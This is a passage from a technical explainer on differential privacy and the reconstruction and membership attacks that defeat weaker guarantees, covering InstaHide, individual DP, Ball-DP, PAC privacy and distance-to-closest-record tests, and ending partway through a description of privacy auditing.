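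These figures are pessimistic because they use only ε and δ. With Gaussian noise, k records can move the true answer at most k times as far as one record, so the parameter μ becomes kμ. A Gaussian mechanism with VaultGemma's ε and δ has μ of about 0.33. If the number appeared in ten records, the trade-off function would cap an attacker's chance of guessing it at 0.4% instead of 49%, though 0.4% is still millions of times the baseline.

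The memorisation test that VaultGemma passed also covered near-copies that differed by up to 10%. But the developers spread the test passages evenly across sources and did not target text that appears many times in the training data. The test is therefore weak evidence about whether the model memorised repeated text, such as a phone number at the foot of 50 emails.

The harm that a test measures also matters. The Gemma 3 models were trained without differential privacy, and the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) states that Google's classifier found no personal information in the training text they reproduced. A private model that leaked no personal information in such a test would have done no better. In an early study of GPT-2, Lukas and colleagues (2023) found that DP training substantially reduced leaks of personal details, while deleting the details from the training text did not fully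 prevent them.

A developer can avoid the problem by treating everything from one person as a single record. This requires adding more noise and knowing who wrote what, which is often unclear for text collected from the web.

### Relatives and linked records

Grouping records by person doesn't protect a secret that also appears in someone else's records. If a colleague quotes a private message in a reply, removing all of the original author's records still leaves the quotation in the dataset.

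Relatives' records pose a similar problem. Suppose each of two siblings has an even chance of carrying a genetic variant, and their true carrier statuses match 90% of the time. Both answer a survey by randomised response with ε = ln 3, and the attacker sees both reports.

1. A report of 1 from the target multiplies the odds that the target carries the variant by 3.
2. The sibling reports 1 with probability 0.7 if the target carries the variant and 0.3 if not. A report of 1 from the sibling therefore multiplies the odds by 7/3.
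3. Together, the two reports multiply the odds by 7 and raise the attacker's belief from 50% to 87.5%.

The guarantee for one record allows a factor of only 3. If the target had refused to take part, the sibling's report alone would have raised the attacker's belief to 70%.

As with Athena and her twin, this doesn't contradict the guarantee, which limits only the effect of changing the target's own record. An accuracy score wouldn't show the extra leak, because the attacker's best guess is still whatever the target reported, which is right 75% of the time. But the attacker now knows which guesses to trust. When the reports agree, which happens 60% of the time, the guess is right 87.5% of the time. When they disagree, it is right only 56% of the time.

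Thudi and colleagues explicitly assume that people enter the dataset independently. Their proof pairs each dataset that contains the target with the same dataset without the target, and under this assumption the ratio between the probabilities of the two datasets is the same for every pair. If a family of four always joins together, no dataset lacks just one of them, and the attacker is comparing datasets that differ in four records. With even prior odds and ε = 1, the limit on precision then rises from 73% to 98%.

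### Text that language models can restore

Some systems add noise to a text before it leaves the user's device. A common method represents each word as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, adds noise to the numbers and outputs the word closest to the result. Other methods draw a replacement at random from a list of similar words. Most of these methods satisfy metric privacy, with a separate budget for each word.

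These budgets add up quickly. In *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction*, Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues (2025) calculate that ε = 1 per word gives a Yelp review of average length a total budget of about 208. The unit also varies between methods. In an example from *Beyond Theoretical Bounds* (2026), one method divides a short request to play music into 8 tokens and two others divide it into 12, so the same ε per token gives the whole sentence a budget of either 8ε or 12ε. Replacing words one for one also reveals the exact length of the original.

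Pang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction of Differentially Private Text Sanitization via Large Language Models*, tested whether language models could undo word-level noise. They altered 284 short Wikipedia passages, showed a model an altered passage with its original, and asked it to restore the others. They then counted the names, dates, places and similar details that the noise had removed and the model restored.

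| Model | Result | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | Passages with at least one detail restored | 4% | 38% | 63% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | Removed details restored | 0.4% | 7% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | Passages with at least one detail restored | 6% | 65% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | Removed details restored | 0.7% | 17% | 47% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Passages with at least one detail restored | 9% | 77% | 94% |
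| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Removed details restored | 1% | 27% | 56% |

Pang and colleagues emphasise the success rates per passage, such as 94%, but they count a passage as a success if even one detail is restored. The models had also probably seen these passages in training. In one example at ε = 8, the altered text still contained the words "eurovision song" and the year 2014, and GPT-4 restored the host city and the title of the previous year's winning song, which anyone who recognised the event could have looked up.

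The post-processing guarantee doesn't cover this attack, because a model trained on the original passage is a second, unprotected release of it. Pang and colleagues also tried smaller models on passages they describe as unseen. The best of these models restored at least one detail in 64% of passages at ε = 12, but only 18% of all the removed details. Even this control is doubtful, because the passages again came from Wikipedia, which was in those models' training data.

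Tong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Text Sanitization*, worked out the best possible attack for someone who has never seen the text. If the altered word is y and the rest of the altered sentence is c, the attacker chooses the original word x that maximises

Pr(y | x) · Pr(x) · Pr(c | x, y).

The first factor is the chance that the noise turned x into y, the second is how common x is, and the third is how well x fits the context. On a set of film reviews at ε = 4, a practical version of this attack recovered 50% of the sensitive words. The estimated ceiling was 52.5%, or 49.9% without the context, so nearly all of the achievable success came from knowing the noise and the word frequencies. Context mattered more in a test at ε = 2, where it raised the ceiling by 30%. These recovery rates are within what the guarantee allows. For a word with 20 equally likely originals,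 pure DP at ε = 4 permits a success rate of 74%.

Meisenbacher and colleagues found that what helps restore a text's meaning can make its author harder to identify. They altered Yelp reviews from ten prolific authors and asked language models to reconstruct the originals. They then trained classifiers to identify the author, using either original reviews or reviews altered in the same way. The budget in the table is ε = 1 per word for a review of average length. A similarity of 1 means two texts have the same meaning.

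| Text | Similarity to original | Author named, classifier trained on originals | Author named, classifier trained on altered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered review | 0.42 | 43% | 83% |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o mini | 0.62 | 33% | 69% |
| Rewritten by Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.59 | 58% | 79% |

The classifier identified the author of unprotected reviews 95% of the time. Rewriting the altered reviews with either model brought them closer to their original meaning. GPT-4o mini also made the authors harder to identify, probably because it replaced some of their style with its own. An attacker who has the altered review can choose whether to rewrite it, so rewriting protects the author only if the user publishes just the rewritten version.

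The method in *Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) randomly alters individual characters, aiming to let a language model restore ordinary words but not sensitive ones. In one test at ε = 5.5, a model restored about 70% of the ordinary words and under 20% of the sensitive ones. The sensitive words were hard to guess because they were rare, so a common name might be less safe.

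*SpliTEE* (2026) describes a system that protects prompts with secure hardware and differentially private noise. Without the noise, 72% of the tokens in an attacker's reconstruction were correct, and using a language model to tidy up the wording raised this to 89%. With the noise, an attack designed to account for it got only 13% of tokens right, which is less than the 22% that unrelated prompts share on average.

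### Definitions that protect only the actual dataset

Ordinary differential privacy covers every pair of neighbouring datasets, including those that look nothing like the real one. Individual differential privacy (IDP) covers only the pairs that include the actual dataset. Its supporters argue that people need deniability only in the data the curator really holds. A group of economists and statisticians who wanted the US Census Bureau to stop using differential privacy suggested that such mechanisms might be a sensible alternative.

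Individual differential privacy (IDP) allows much less noise than ordinary DP. Under ordinary DP, the curator scales the noise to the largest change one record could make to the answer in any dataset. Under IDP, the curator considers only the largest change one record could make in the actual dataset, called the local sensitivity. In *Reconstruction Attacks on Aggressive Relaxations of Differential Privacy*, Protivash, Durrell and colleagues (2022) showed that an attacker can use this difference to rebuild practically any dataset, however small ε is.

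Suppose two people in a dataset have incomes between 1 and 10, and the attacker wants to find out how many people are in that range. Each question below uses a privacy budget of 10^−10.

1. The attacker asks whether more than three people have incomes in that range, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Changing one record could raise the count to three at most, so the answer would still be no. The local sensitivity is zero, and the mechanism returns exactly 0. The attacker concludes that the count is at most two.
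2. The attacker asks whether more than two people do. Changing one record could now turn the no into a yes, so the mechanism adds noise and returns a number such as 9,450,462,192.9. The attacker concludes that the count is two or three.
3. The only count that fits both answers is two.

The attacker can narrow the range until they find every income to the nearest cent, then ask about the ages of people with each income, and so on. A smaller ε makes the attack easier, because larger noise is easier to recognise.

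Protivash and colleagues ran the attack on a bank's records of 45,211 people with 17 attributes each. They recovered the entire dataset with 5.4 million questions and a total ε of about 0.0005. A similar attack on exact answers took 5.2 million questions, so the privacy protection barely increased the number needed. They needed two questions to find out whether a particular person was in the data.

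Adding some noise to every answer doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker can repeat a question and measure how widely the answers vary. This reveals the noise level and therefore the local sensitivity. In simulations, the attacker identified the noise level correctly 98.8% of the time with 100 repetitions, and in all two million trials with 1,000 repetitions. The result doesn't depend on ε, because the attacker can divide any privacy budget among the repetitions.

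Bootstrap differential privacy has a similar flaw. Its guarantee covers only datasets whose records all occur in the actual dataset. If an attacker asks whether any record fits a description, the mechanism returns an exact 0 when none does, an exact 1 when all do, and a noisy answer otherwise. The attacker can therefore list every distinct record but can't determine how many copies of each there are.

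Ordinary DP and IDP both compose and withstand post-processing, so those two properties are not enough to prevent reconstruction. Protivash and colleagues identify group privacy as the missing property. Under ordinary DP, an analyst can turn any dataset of n records into any other by changing one record at a time, so the probability of an output differs between them by a factor of at most e^(nε). This bound loosens as more records change, which weakens the guarantee for a person with many records, but it still protects the dataset as a whole. For the bank's data, with the total ε the attack used, nε is about 24.5. The answers could therefore have multiplied the attacker's chance of guessing the whole dataset by at most about 2^35, a negligible gain against nearly 770,000 unknown entries. The record-by-record argument fails under IDP, which does not limit how much output probabilities differ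 between two datasets that both differ from the actual one.

Rényi DP and f-DP also relax the original definition, but both keep group privacy, so this attack doesn't work against them. Changes to the training algorithm can also leave records recoverable. Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Privacy*, intercepted gradients in simulated federated learning and searched for images that would produce them. DP-SGD made the reconstructions much worse and moderately reduced accuracy. A variant called PDP-SGD, which relies on explicit regularisation, kept the model accurate but did not stop the reconstruction attack, probably because regularisation changes what the model learns without hiding the gradient that each device sends.

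## Guarantees against reconstruction that fall short of differential privacy

A hospital that trains a model on scans may want to keep the scans secret without hiding whose scans it used. Noise that hides membership often makes the model less accurate, so researchers have looked for weaker guarantees that only prevent recovery of a record. Some of these guarantees keep the definition of differential privacy and allow a very large ε. Others hide fewer of the possible changes to a record, or assume that the attacker knows less.

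### How fast ε can grow with the size of a record

Balle and colleagues argue for a large ε because a blind guess rarely comes close to a record with many coordinates. The earlier example assumed that the attacker knew only that the record lay in a ball. They also consider an attacker with a rough idea of the record, described by a Gaussian prior centred on a best guess w, with standard deviation s in each of d coordinates. If a guess within distance η counts as a success, their condition on the prior is

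s ≥ 2η/√d.

The best guess, w, is typically s√d from the record, so the condition requires this distance to be at least 2η. By a standard tail bound, the chance that w lies within η of the record is at most e^(−0.318d). For d = 784, this baseline κ is about 10^−108, and κe^ε stays below one in a million until ε reaches about 235. As with the ball, ε can grow with d, as long as it grows more slowly than d.

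If s is only half the required size, guessing w succeeds about half the time, and κe^ε exceeds 1 even at ε = 1. Enlarging a photograph to four times as many pixels raises d but adds almost no uncertainty, so it doesn't justify a larger ε either.

Reconstruction can also fail for reasons that no guarantee covers. Against MNIST models trained without differential privacy, Balle and colleagues' attack had an average squared error of 0.0089. When the attacker did not know the model's random starting parameters, the error rose to 0.0695, three times the error of the most similar image the attacker already had. Training 500 practice models for each of 10,000 practice targets did not help. Keeping the starting parameters secret has no downside, but this result does not rule out a better attack.

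### Medical images at an ε of a billion

Ziller, Mueller and colleagues, in *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging* (2024), tested far larger values of ε on three tasks. The first was to sort 1.3 million radiology images into 165 classes, the second was to identify which of 10,015 photographed skin lesions needed immediate treatment, and the third was to outline the liver and any tumours in 131 CT scans.

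The table gives test scores in per cent. Scores for the two classification tasks are correlations, with 0 for random predictions and 100 for perfect ones. Scores for the outlines measure overlap with the correct outline. The radiology model used ε values of 32 and 10^12, while the others used 20 and 10^9.

| Task | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | ε = 20 or 32 | ε = 10^9 or 10^12 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
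| Radiology images | 65.0 | 68.8 | 70.0 | 70.8 | 71.8 |
| Skin lesions | 15.6 | 37.5 | 42.8 | 52.0 | 51.7 |
| Liver outline | 42.8 | 74.7 | 79.1 | 91.2 | 91.6 |
| Tumour outline | 1.0 | 3.0 | 5.6 | 29.7 | 28.4 |

At ε = 20, the model was useless for finding tumours. At ε = 10^9, the scores for skin lesions and CT scans did not differ significantly from those without privacy.

In the attack described in the study's preprint, *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging* (2023), a dishonest federated learning server chooses the network and the training settings, including a batch of one image, so that it can calculate the image exactly from the gradient. A reconstruction counted as a success if its structural similarity to the original was above 80%. The attack recovered every image without differential privacy and none at any ε in the table. It began to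 work again at ε = 10^15, where it recovered 39% of the CT scans almost perfectly. The server's control over the settings also mattered, because with the real batch size of 3,328 it could reconstruct fewer than 5% of the radiology images even without added noise.

Ziller and colleagues write that very large budgets "can render reconstruction attacks impossible". Their experiment shows only that the attack they tested failed. Their theoretical limits on an attacker's success reach 100% at ε = 10^9. The argument from dimension doesn't apply either, because ε is a thousand times the dimension d even for an image with a million pixel values.

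The noise levels help explain the result. For the skin photographs at ε = 10^9, the noise in each coordinate of the gradient had a standard deviation of 2% of the clipping threshold. In a network with a million parameters, the total length of that noise is about 20 times the threshold, which can be enough to ruin a calculation that recovers the picture directly from the gradient. An attacker with a shortlist of images could instead compute one inner product per candidate, as in the prior-aware attack. If the candidates had perpendicular gradients at the full clipped length, the correct image would score about 50 standard deviations above the others, and the attacker would practically always succeed.

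Other work suggests that an ε of a billion is too high. Hayes and colleagues' gradient attack worked on small colour photographs at an ε below 10,000, and Bourne and Allison's lower limits on error reach zero by ε = 64.

Ziller and colleagues acknowledge that future attacks may do better and warn that their results do not make every ε acceptable. Their guarantee also covers only single images, but some patients contributed several to the radiology collection. They recommend a very large ε only when the alternative is no differential privacy. This advice is sensible because the noise barely reduced these models' accuracy and stopped at least one strong attack.

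### Protecting only against similar records

A designer can prove a guarantee with a small ε by narrowing the set of changes the guarantee covers. *Ball Differential Privacy* applies this idea to classifiers trained on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place similar texts or images close together. A mechanism satisfies (r, ε, δ)-Ball-DP if the usual differential privacy inequality holds whenever one record replaces another within distance r. An attacker may then narrow the target down to a ball of radius r but can't reliably tell which record in the ball it is. Metric privacy weakens steadily with distance, whereas Ball-DP uses the same ε throughout the ball and requires nothing beyond it.

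The saving in noise comes from a limit on how far one record can move the trained parameters. For a convex classifier trained on n records with regularisation strength λ, replacing a record with one at distance r moves the parameters by at most

L·r/(λn),

where L measures how quickly a record's gradient changes as the record changes. The mechanism adds Gaussian noise in proportion to this distance. If every record has length at most B, two records can be up to 2B apart, so ordinary DP needs noise for r = 2B. Choosing r = B/2 requires only a quarter as much.

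Tests at ε = 2 set r to the median distance between records with the same label. Accuracy rose from 27% under ordinary DP to 64% on a set of banking questions, from 66% to 74% on CIFAR-10, and from 85.6% to 86.2% on news articles. With r at the 95th percentile of distances, accuracy on the banking questions was 52%. The gains described in the paper's commentary are smaller than those in its table of results. The benefit shrinks as ε grows. Across three kinds of classifier for film reviews, it was 2.7 to 4.8 percentage points at ε = 8 and 0.5 to 1.5 at ε = 32.

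The audit of the guarantee used an attacker with ten equally likely candidates inside the ball. The attacker trains a model with each candidate and picks the one whose parameters are closest to the released ones, which is the best possible attack on this mechanism. It identified the right record about as often under Ball-DP as under ordinary DP. This largely follows from the design, because the noise shrinks in proportion to the ball that contains the candidates. At ε = 2 and δ = 10^−6, the upper limit on the attacker's success rate is about 20% in both cases.

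Candidates outside the ball get less protection. If they lie up to 4r from a reference record, the limit with the same noise rises to about 70%. With r = B/2, the release also satisfies ordinary DP, but with ε just under 10. Much of the extra accuracy therefore comes from accepting this weaker ordinary guarantee, while Ball-DP specifies which pairs of records are still protected at ε = 2.

Ball-DP as tested does not protect labels, because it treats records with different labels as infinitely far apart. If the label is a diagnosis and the curator publishes the number of patients with each diagnosis, an informed adversary can subtract the known patients to find the target's diagnosis. The radius can also leak information if the curator calculates it from private records without protecting that calculation.

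### Estimating the leak by simulation

Ball-DP still requires a proof of how far one record can move the output, and such a proof can be very hard to find for a complicated program. *PAC Privacy* (Xiao and Devadas, 2022) replaces the proof with simulation. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", a term from learning theory. The designer specifies a distribution for the whole dataset and a test for a successful attack, such as recovering a record to within a given error. The mechanism is PAC-private if no attacker who knows the distribution and the mechanism can pass this test with probability 1 − δ or more. Every attacker then fails with probability greater than δ, so a larger δ means better privacy, whereas in DP it means worse privacy.

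Let p be the attacker's best chance of success without the output and s the chance with it. If the output carries I bits of mutual information about the dataset, then

s·log₂(s/p) + (1 − s)·log₂((1 − s)/(1 − p)) ≤ I

whenever s is at least p. To see why, compare an output computed from the real dataset with one computed from an independent dataset. The KL divergence between these two situations, taken over dataset and output together, is the mutual information. Checking whether an attack succeeded is a form of processing, so it cannot increase the divergence. In the situation with the independent dataset, the attack succeeds with probability at most p.

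To control I, the designer runs the program on many simulated datasets, measures how much its output varies, and adds Gaussian noise accordingly. If the output is a single number with variance v, noise with variance σ² limits the leak to ½·log₂(1 + v/σ²) bits. The designer doesn't need to know how the program works internally, and running more simulations raises the confidence that the guarantee holds.

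Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 incomes between zero and $10 million, and the average varies from one random dataset to another with a standard deviation of $500. Adding noise with a standard deviation of about $1,300 limits the leak to 0.1 bits. Ordinary DP with ε = 1 needs Laplace noise with a scale of $10,000, because a single income could move the average that far. The smaller noise is enough for typical datasets, but if someone who earns $10 million is included, the average rises by more than seven times the standard deviation of the noise, which reveals that such a person took part.

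The reduction in noise can be even larger for releases with many coordinates. Noise that protects against every possible change to a d-dimensional output generally has to grow with √d. Xiao and Devadas show that the noise for PAC Privacy can stay roughly constant in many practical cases.

A small leak can still greatly increase an attacker's chance of success. If 0.1 bits leak and the attacker's blind guess is right 10% of the time, the formula limits the attacker's success rate to 23%. For one of a million equally likely secrets, the limit is 0.86%, about 8,600 times the baseline. The limit cannot be much lower, because a mechanism that publishes the secret in 0.5% of runs also leaks 0.1 bits. Ordinary DP with ε = 1 would keep the attacker's chance below three in a million.

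The approach has since reached image generators, in *Protecting Sensitive Data in Image Synthesis via PAC-Private Adaptation for Diffusion Models*.

### An exact count that resists reconstruction

An attacker who is uncertain about everyone may learn little about one person even from an exact statistic. Cohen and colleagues prove this for a mechanism that publishes the exact share of people with some trait. If the share is below a threshold τ or above 1 − τ, the mechanism reveals only that it has stopped. The attacker picks one person and guesses whether they have the trait, or declines to guess.

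This mechanism satisfies Narcissus resiliency, which compares how often a guess matches the real dataset with how often it matches a fresh one. If the published share is 30%, a guess that a particular person has the trait is right 30% of the time for the real dataset. For a fresh dataset from the same population, the chance of being right is the population's true share, which is very likely to be close to 30%. The attacker therefore learns almost nothing from the exact figure beyond a fact about the population.

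The threshold is necessary because this comparison fails for rare traits. Suppose 100,000 people take part and the trait has a frequency of one in 10 billion. If the published share is above zero, someone in the dataset has the trait, so a guess that a random participant has it is right with a probability of at least one in 100,000, compared with one in 10 billion for a random member of a fresh dataset. With ε = 1, δ = 10^−6 and 100,000 people, Cohen and colleagues' formula sets the threshold τ at about 1.3%, so the mechanism gives exact answers unless a trait is quite rare or nearly universal.

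The mechanism does not satisfy differential privacy for any finite ε and any δ below 1. It uses no randomness, so an informed adversary who knows everyone else's answers can subtract them from the count and learn the target's answer with certainty. The proof of Narcissus resiliency assumes that the records are independent draws from one population and that the attacker sees only the output.

### Two harmless outputs that reveal a secret

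This kind of protection can disappear when the curator answers a second question. For example, the two exact referendum counts together revealed one person's vote.

Cohen and colleagues give a more extreme example. A dataset contains two random 128-bit strings, x and y, and the attacker wants x. One mechanism publishes u = y. Another publishes v = x ⊕ y, the exclusive-or, which has a 1 wherever the two strings differ. Each output on its own is a random string independent of x, so each mechanism satisfies Narcissus resiliency with ε = 0 and δ = 0. But an attacker who sees both outputs can compute u ⊕ v = x. With four bits, if x is 1011 and y is 0110, then v is 1101, and combining 0110 with 1101 gives 1011. The attacker recovers x every time, while the same guess would match the x in a fresh dataset with probability 2^−128.

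The failure comes from protecting only x. Each output carries 128 bits of information about the whole dataset, so a limit on total mutual information would count both as leaks. If the curator fixes both releases in advance and uses independent randomness for each, their leaks add up to at most 256 bits, the size of the dataset. Xiao and Devadas can therefore limit the combined risk by adding up leaks, even though two mechanisms that each pass a test for one particular attack may fail it together.

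Cohen and colleagues recover composition in a restricted setting, where their definition must hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets with ε = 0. If k mechanisms satisfy this version with parameters δ₁ to δ_k, their combined outputs satisfy it with parameter 2(δ₁ + … + δ_k). They prove this by showing that each mechanism's output distributions on neighbouring datasets must be close in total variation. Composition holds because this version of the definition is a form of differential privacy.

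### Membership and reconstruction in synthetic tables

Experiments by Golob and colleagues on synthetic tables suggest that membership and reconstruction attacks can respond differently to ε. They scored reconstruction from 0 to 100, with more credit for correct guesses of rare values. On a census dataset, raising ε from 0.1 to 10 increased the attacks' average score by 5.7 to 11.4 points, depending on the generator, and the score levelled off above ε = 10. They contrast this with earlier tests of two of the six generators, in which membership attacks kept getting stronger up to ε = 1,000.

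Their explanation is that an attacker inferring membership has to learn only one bit per record, and a synthetic table can keep leaking that bit long after its broad statistics have stopped changing. Reconstruction requires learning the values of many attributes at once, and ten hidden attributes with five values each have almost 10 million combinations. An attacker attempting reconstruction therefore exhausts the relationships that the generator can represent while ε can still increase.

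The limited generators are the more convincing part of this explanation. Golob and colleagues' score averages over attributes and credits each correct value, so an attacker can score well without finding a whole combination. They also took the membership results from another study instead of measuring both risks in one experiment. Still, the levelling off occurred in generators with very different designs, including graphical models and a genetic search, so it isn't specific to one algorithm.

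Some generators without any privacy guarantee resisted reconstruction just as well as a differentially private one. The study's strongest attack scored 23.8 against ARF and 24.9 against CTGAN, which have no guarantee, and 25.7 against MST, which is differentially private, at ε = 10. Guessing the most common value scored about 10. Golob and colleagues describe the ceiling on reconstruction for private generators as "measured, not promised", and that caution applies even more to generators with no guarantee.

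Membership and reconstruction attacks produced almost the same ranking of the generators, but gave conflicting results for about a third of individual records. The average risk from both attacks can therefore be low even when some people are exposed to only one of them.

### When membership is the secret

A guarantee that covers only reconstruction is a poor choice if taking part in the dataset is itself sensitive. Balle and colleagues point out that a person's presence in a health dataset can reveal that a doctor tested or treated them for a condition. Ziller and colleagues reply that an attacker must already have a patient's scan to test whether it was in the training data, and learns little more from the answer, so patients probably worry more about reconstruction. They accept that a model needs a smaller ε when it must protect membership.

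Their reply works well for scans, because anyone who has an image of a liver tumour already knows about the tumour. It fails for a registry of HIV patients in which each record contains only an age, a sex and a postcode. A neighbour may already know all three, so reconstructing the record would reveal nothing new, but learning that the person is in the registry would reveal that they have HIV.

### Shortlists and assumed priors

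Even if membership is public, reconstruction is much easier than the argument from dimension implies when the attacker has a short list of candidates. With m equally likely candidates, the baseline κ is 1/m, however many pixels each picture has. Keeping κe^ε below 1/2 requires ε below 1.6 for ten candidates and below 13 for a million. Balle and colleagues proved that protecting every possible list of two records, at suitable prior odds, amounts to differential privacy.

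Defenders of weaker guarantees reply that realistic attackers don't have such lists. Ziller and colleagues argue that hospitals guard their images closely and that someone with access to them would have little reason to attack the model. But an attacker might make a list from other sources, for example by editing a patient's old scan to show the liver with and without a tumour. Ball-DP is a better answer, since the designer can choose r to cover the lists an attacker is likely to have. Ball-DP would still fail in this example if the label recorded whether there was a tumour.

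The prior raises a similar difficulty, because a guarantee for one distribution may not cover an attacker with better information. Xiao and Devadas reply that every claim about reconstruction needs a prior, since someone who already knows the data can reproduce it whatever the mechanism does. They also show that a curator can create the uncertainty by including each record from a larger pool with probability 1/2. The distribution then comes from the curator's coin flips and needs no assumption about the world. An attacker who knows the entire pool still has to work out which records the curator used.

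This makes the prior reliable for membership in the sample but not for the records' contents, where the designer still has to estimate what attackers know. If that estimate is wrong, even a large published ε remains useful, because anyone can recalculate κe^ε with a better prior. A PAC guarantee for one distribution gives no general limit for another, so the curator has to rerun the simulation, and by then it may be too late to add more noise to the release.

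## What a measured leakage score can and cannot show

Many privacy defences come with test results instead of a theorem. The designer runs some attacks, reports how often they succeed, and treats a low score as evidence of safety. Let s be the highest success rate among the attacks someone has tried, s* the rate of the best possible attack, and γ a proved upper limit, such as 1 − f(κ). Apart from sampling error,

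s ≤ s* ≤ γ.

A successful attack raises s and proves that s* is at least that high, while a failed attack leaves s unchanged. If no theorem bounds a defence's leakage, the only known value for γ is 1, so s* could lie anywhere between s and 1.

### InstaHide

InstaHide, which Huang, Song, Li and Arora proposed in 2020, disguises private images so that their owner can publish them and anyone can train an ordinary model on the result. To make one encoding, the owner adds together two private images and k − 2 public ones, using random weights that sum to 1, then flips the sign of each pixel at random. The owner combines the labels using the same weights and publishes the combined labels too. Training an accurate model typically requires 50 or more encodings of each image.

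The designers recommended k = 6 and argued that breaking the scheme would take work proportional to the number of public images raised to the power k. With a million public images, that is 10^36 steps. They had also tested the scheme against some reconstruction attacks, and it won second place in the 2020 Bell Labs Prize. They released 5,000 encodings of 100 secret images as a public challenge.

In *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020) recovered nearly identical copies of all 100 images in under an hour.

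1. Take the absolute value of every pixel, which cancels the sign flips.
2. Train a neural network to judge whether two encodings share a private image. It was right for 91% of test pairs. A second network, which compared an encoding with four others from the same group, was right 96% of the time.
3. Use these judgements to group the encodings. Each private image appears in about 100 of the 5,000.
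4. Read the mixing weights from the published labels.
5. Search for the 100 images that best explain all the encodings, treating the public images as noise.

The last step of the attack reduces noise by averaging, just as averaging 100 noisy copies of a number reduces the noise tenfold. The attack never identifies the public images, whereas the estimate of 10^36 steps presumably assumed that an attacker has to find the right ones by trial and error. Adding more public images even helps the attacker, because their sum then behaves more like the random noise that the attack assumes.

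Publishing only one encoding per image would stop the averaging, but Carlini and colleagues have another attack for that case, which assumes the attacker has the collection of public images. With k = 4, it identified all three public images in 69 of 100 encodings, and subtracting them leaves a near-perfect copy of the private image.

InstaHide had no proved limit on how much one encoding depends on a private image, or on how the leak grows over 100 encodings. Differential privacy provides both limits, but an encoding that satisfies it with a small ε is of little use for training. Carlini and colleagues prove a general version of this conflict. If models trained on encodings can predict 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no labels with 55% accuracy each, an attacker can guess which of two images an encoding came from by predicting all 1,000 labels and picking the image that matches more of them. The two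 images differ on about 500 labels, so if the errors are independent, the attacker is right about 99% of the time.

The theorem concerns telling two known images apart. Carlini and colleagues point out that it does not rule out an encoding that resists reconstruction, and Maeng and colleagues pursue that possibility with their lower bound on average reconstruction error. They note that many encodings once thought private because they resisted a limited set of attacks later proved vulnerable.

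### Distance to the closest record

Companies that sell synthetic tables often support their privacy claims with a test called distance to closest record. For each synthetic record, the tester measures the distance to the nearest training record, usually by adding the differences in numerical attributes to the number of mismatched categories. The tester takes the 5th percentile of these distances, then repeats the calculation for real records that the generator never used. The synthetic table passes if its 5th percentile is at least as large as the one for those real records.

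The test uses distance because a generator that copies its training data produces distances of zero. Mendelevitch and Lesh (2021), in *Fidelity and Privacy of Synthetic Medical Data*, expect the smallest distance in a privacy-preserving dataset to be far from zero, but they also note that a distance of zero need not mean a high risk. If a table contains only sex and ten-year age bands, nearly every synthetic record will match a real one, whoever was in the training data. *Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis* (2024) makes a similar objection about records that naturally cluster together, where the test indicates a risk even though removing any one person would change almost nothing.

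The opposite error is more dangerous. In *The DCR Delusion*, Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) made more than 10,000 synthetic tables using three established generators and three datasets. For seven of the nine generator-dataset pairs, every table passed a strict version of the test that included two related measures. For the other two pairs, 12% and 0.4% of tables failed.

They then ran a membership attack on the same tables. For each target record, the attacker trains 1,000 practice generators, half of them with the target, and learns to recognise tables from generators trained on it. The score is the probability that the attack rates a table made with the target above one made without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They trained one generator, BayNet, on 1,000 US census records, and all its tables passed the distance test. The attack scored at least 0.6 for 200 of the 1,000 records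 and at least 0.8 for 54 of them.

All the tables still passed with the percentile set to any value between 0 and 10. For the combination with 12% failures, the attack did as well on the tables that passed as on the full set.

Tables from two newer generators, both diffusion models, also passed. In most of these tests, an attacker with full access to the model could identify more than 20% of the training records without wrongly flagging any of 200 other records. The average distance, which some researchers use to rank generators, was a poor guide here too. Its correlation with the attack's success ranged from −0.03 to 0.47, where a positive value means that tables further from the training data leaked more. With only ten tables per generator, these correlations are too uncertain to establish a trend in either direction.

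Yao and colleagues traced the highest score, 0.94, to the only person in the census data whose native country was the Netherlands. When a generator called CTGAN had that person's record in its training data, the country appeared in 92% of its synthetic tables, and it never appeared when the record was left out. This rules out (ε, δ)-DP for any δ below about 0.92, however large ε is. The distance test missed the leak because native country is only one of 15 attributes, and the synthetic records that contained the Netherlands were not the closest ones to the real record.

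Differential privacy compares tables made with the record to tables made without it. The distance test uses only a single table made with the record, so no choice of distance or percentile can make it perform that comparison.

Measuring leakage can itself leak private data, because a score calculated from that data without noise releases information about it. Yao and colleagues cite Ganev and De Cristofaro, who showed that an attacker with repeated access to a generator and its distance scores can infer membership and reconstruct entire training records. For example, if a service reports how many records in a submitted table exactly match the training data, an attacker can submit a table with one person's record and learn whether it is in the training data.

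### The most exposed records

An average over records would have hidden most of what the membership attack found. If the 54 most exposed census records had scores of 0.9, the next 146 had 0.7, and the other 800 had 0.5, the average would be 0.55, close to guessing. *Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis* raises the same objection to the distance test, which gives one figure for the whole table even though privacy is promised to each person.

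The highest of many noisy scores tends to be an overestimate. With 1,000 test tables per record, each score has a sampling error of about 0.02. If the attack were guessing for all 1,000 records, the highest score would still be about 0.56. Scores of 0.8 are far above that, so chance can't explain the 54 exposed records.

A tester also has to decide which records to attack. Yao and colleagues first attacked only the 100 most unusual-looking records to save computing time. This method found vulnerable records more often than random sampling would, but when they attacked all 1,000 records, they found it had missed a significant share of the vulnerable ones. A developer who tests only the obvious outliers may therefore miss people at high risk.

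### Turning an attack into a lower limit on ε

Auditing uses a measured attack to estimate ε. Under (ε, δ)-DP, an attack's true-positive rate is at most e^ε times its false-positive rate, plus δ. Rearranging gives

ε ≥ ln((true-positive rate − δ) / false-positive rate).

An audit has four steps.

1. Choose a target record, a replacement for it, and an attack.
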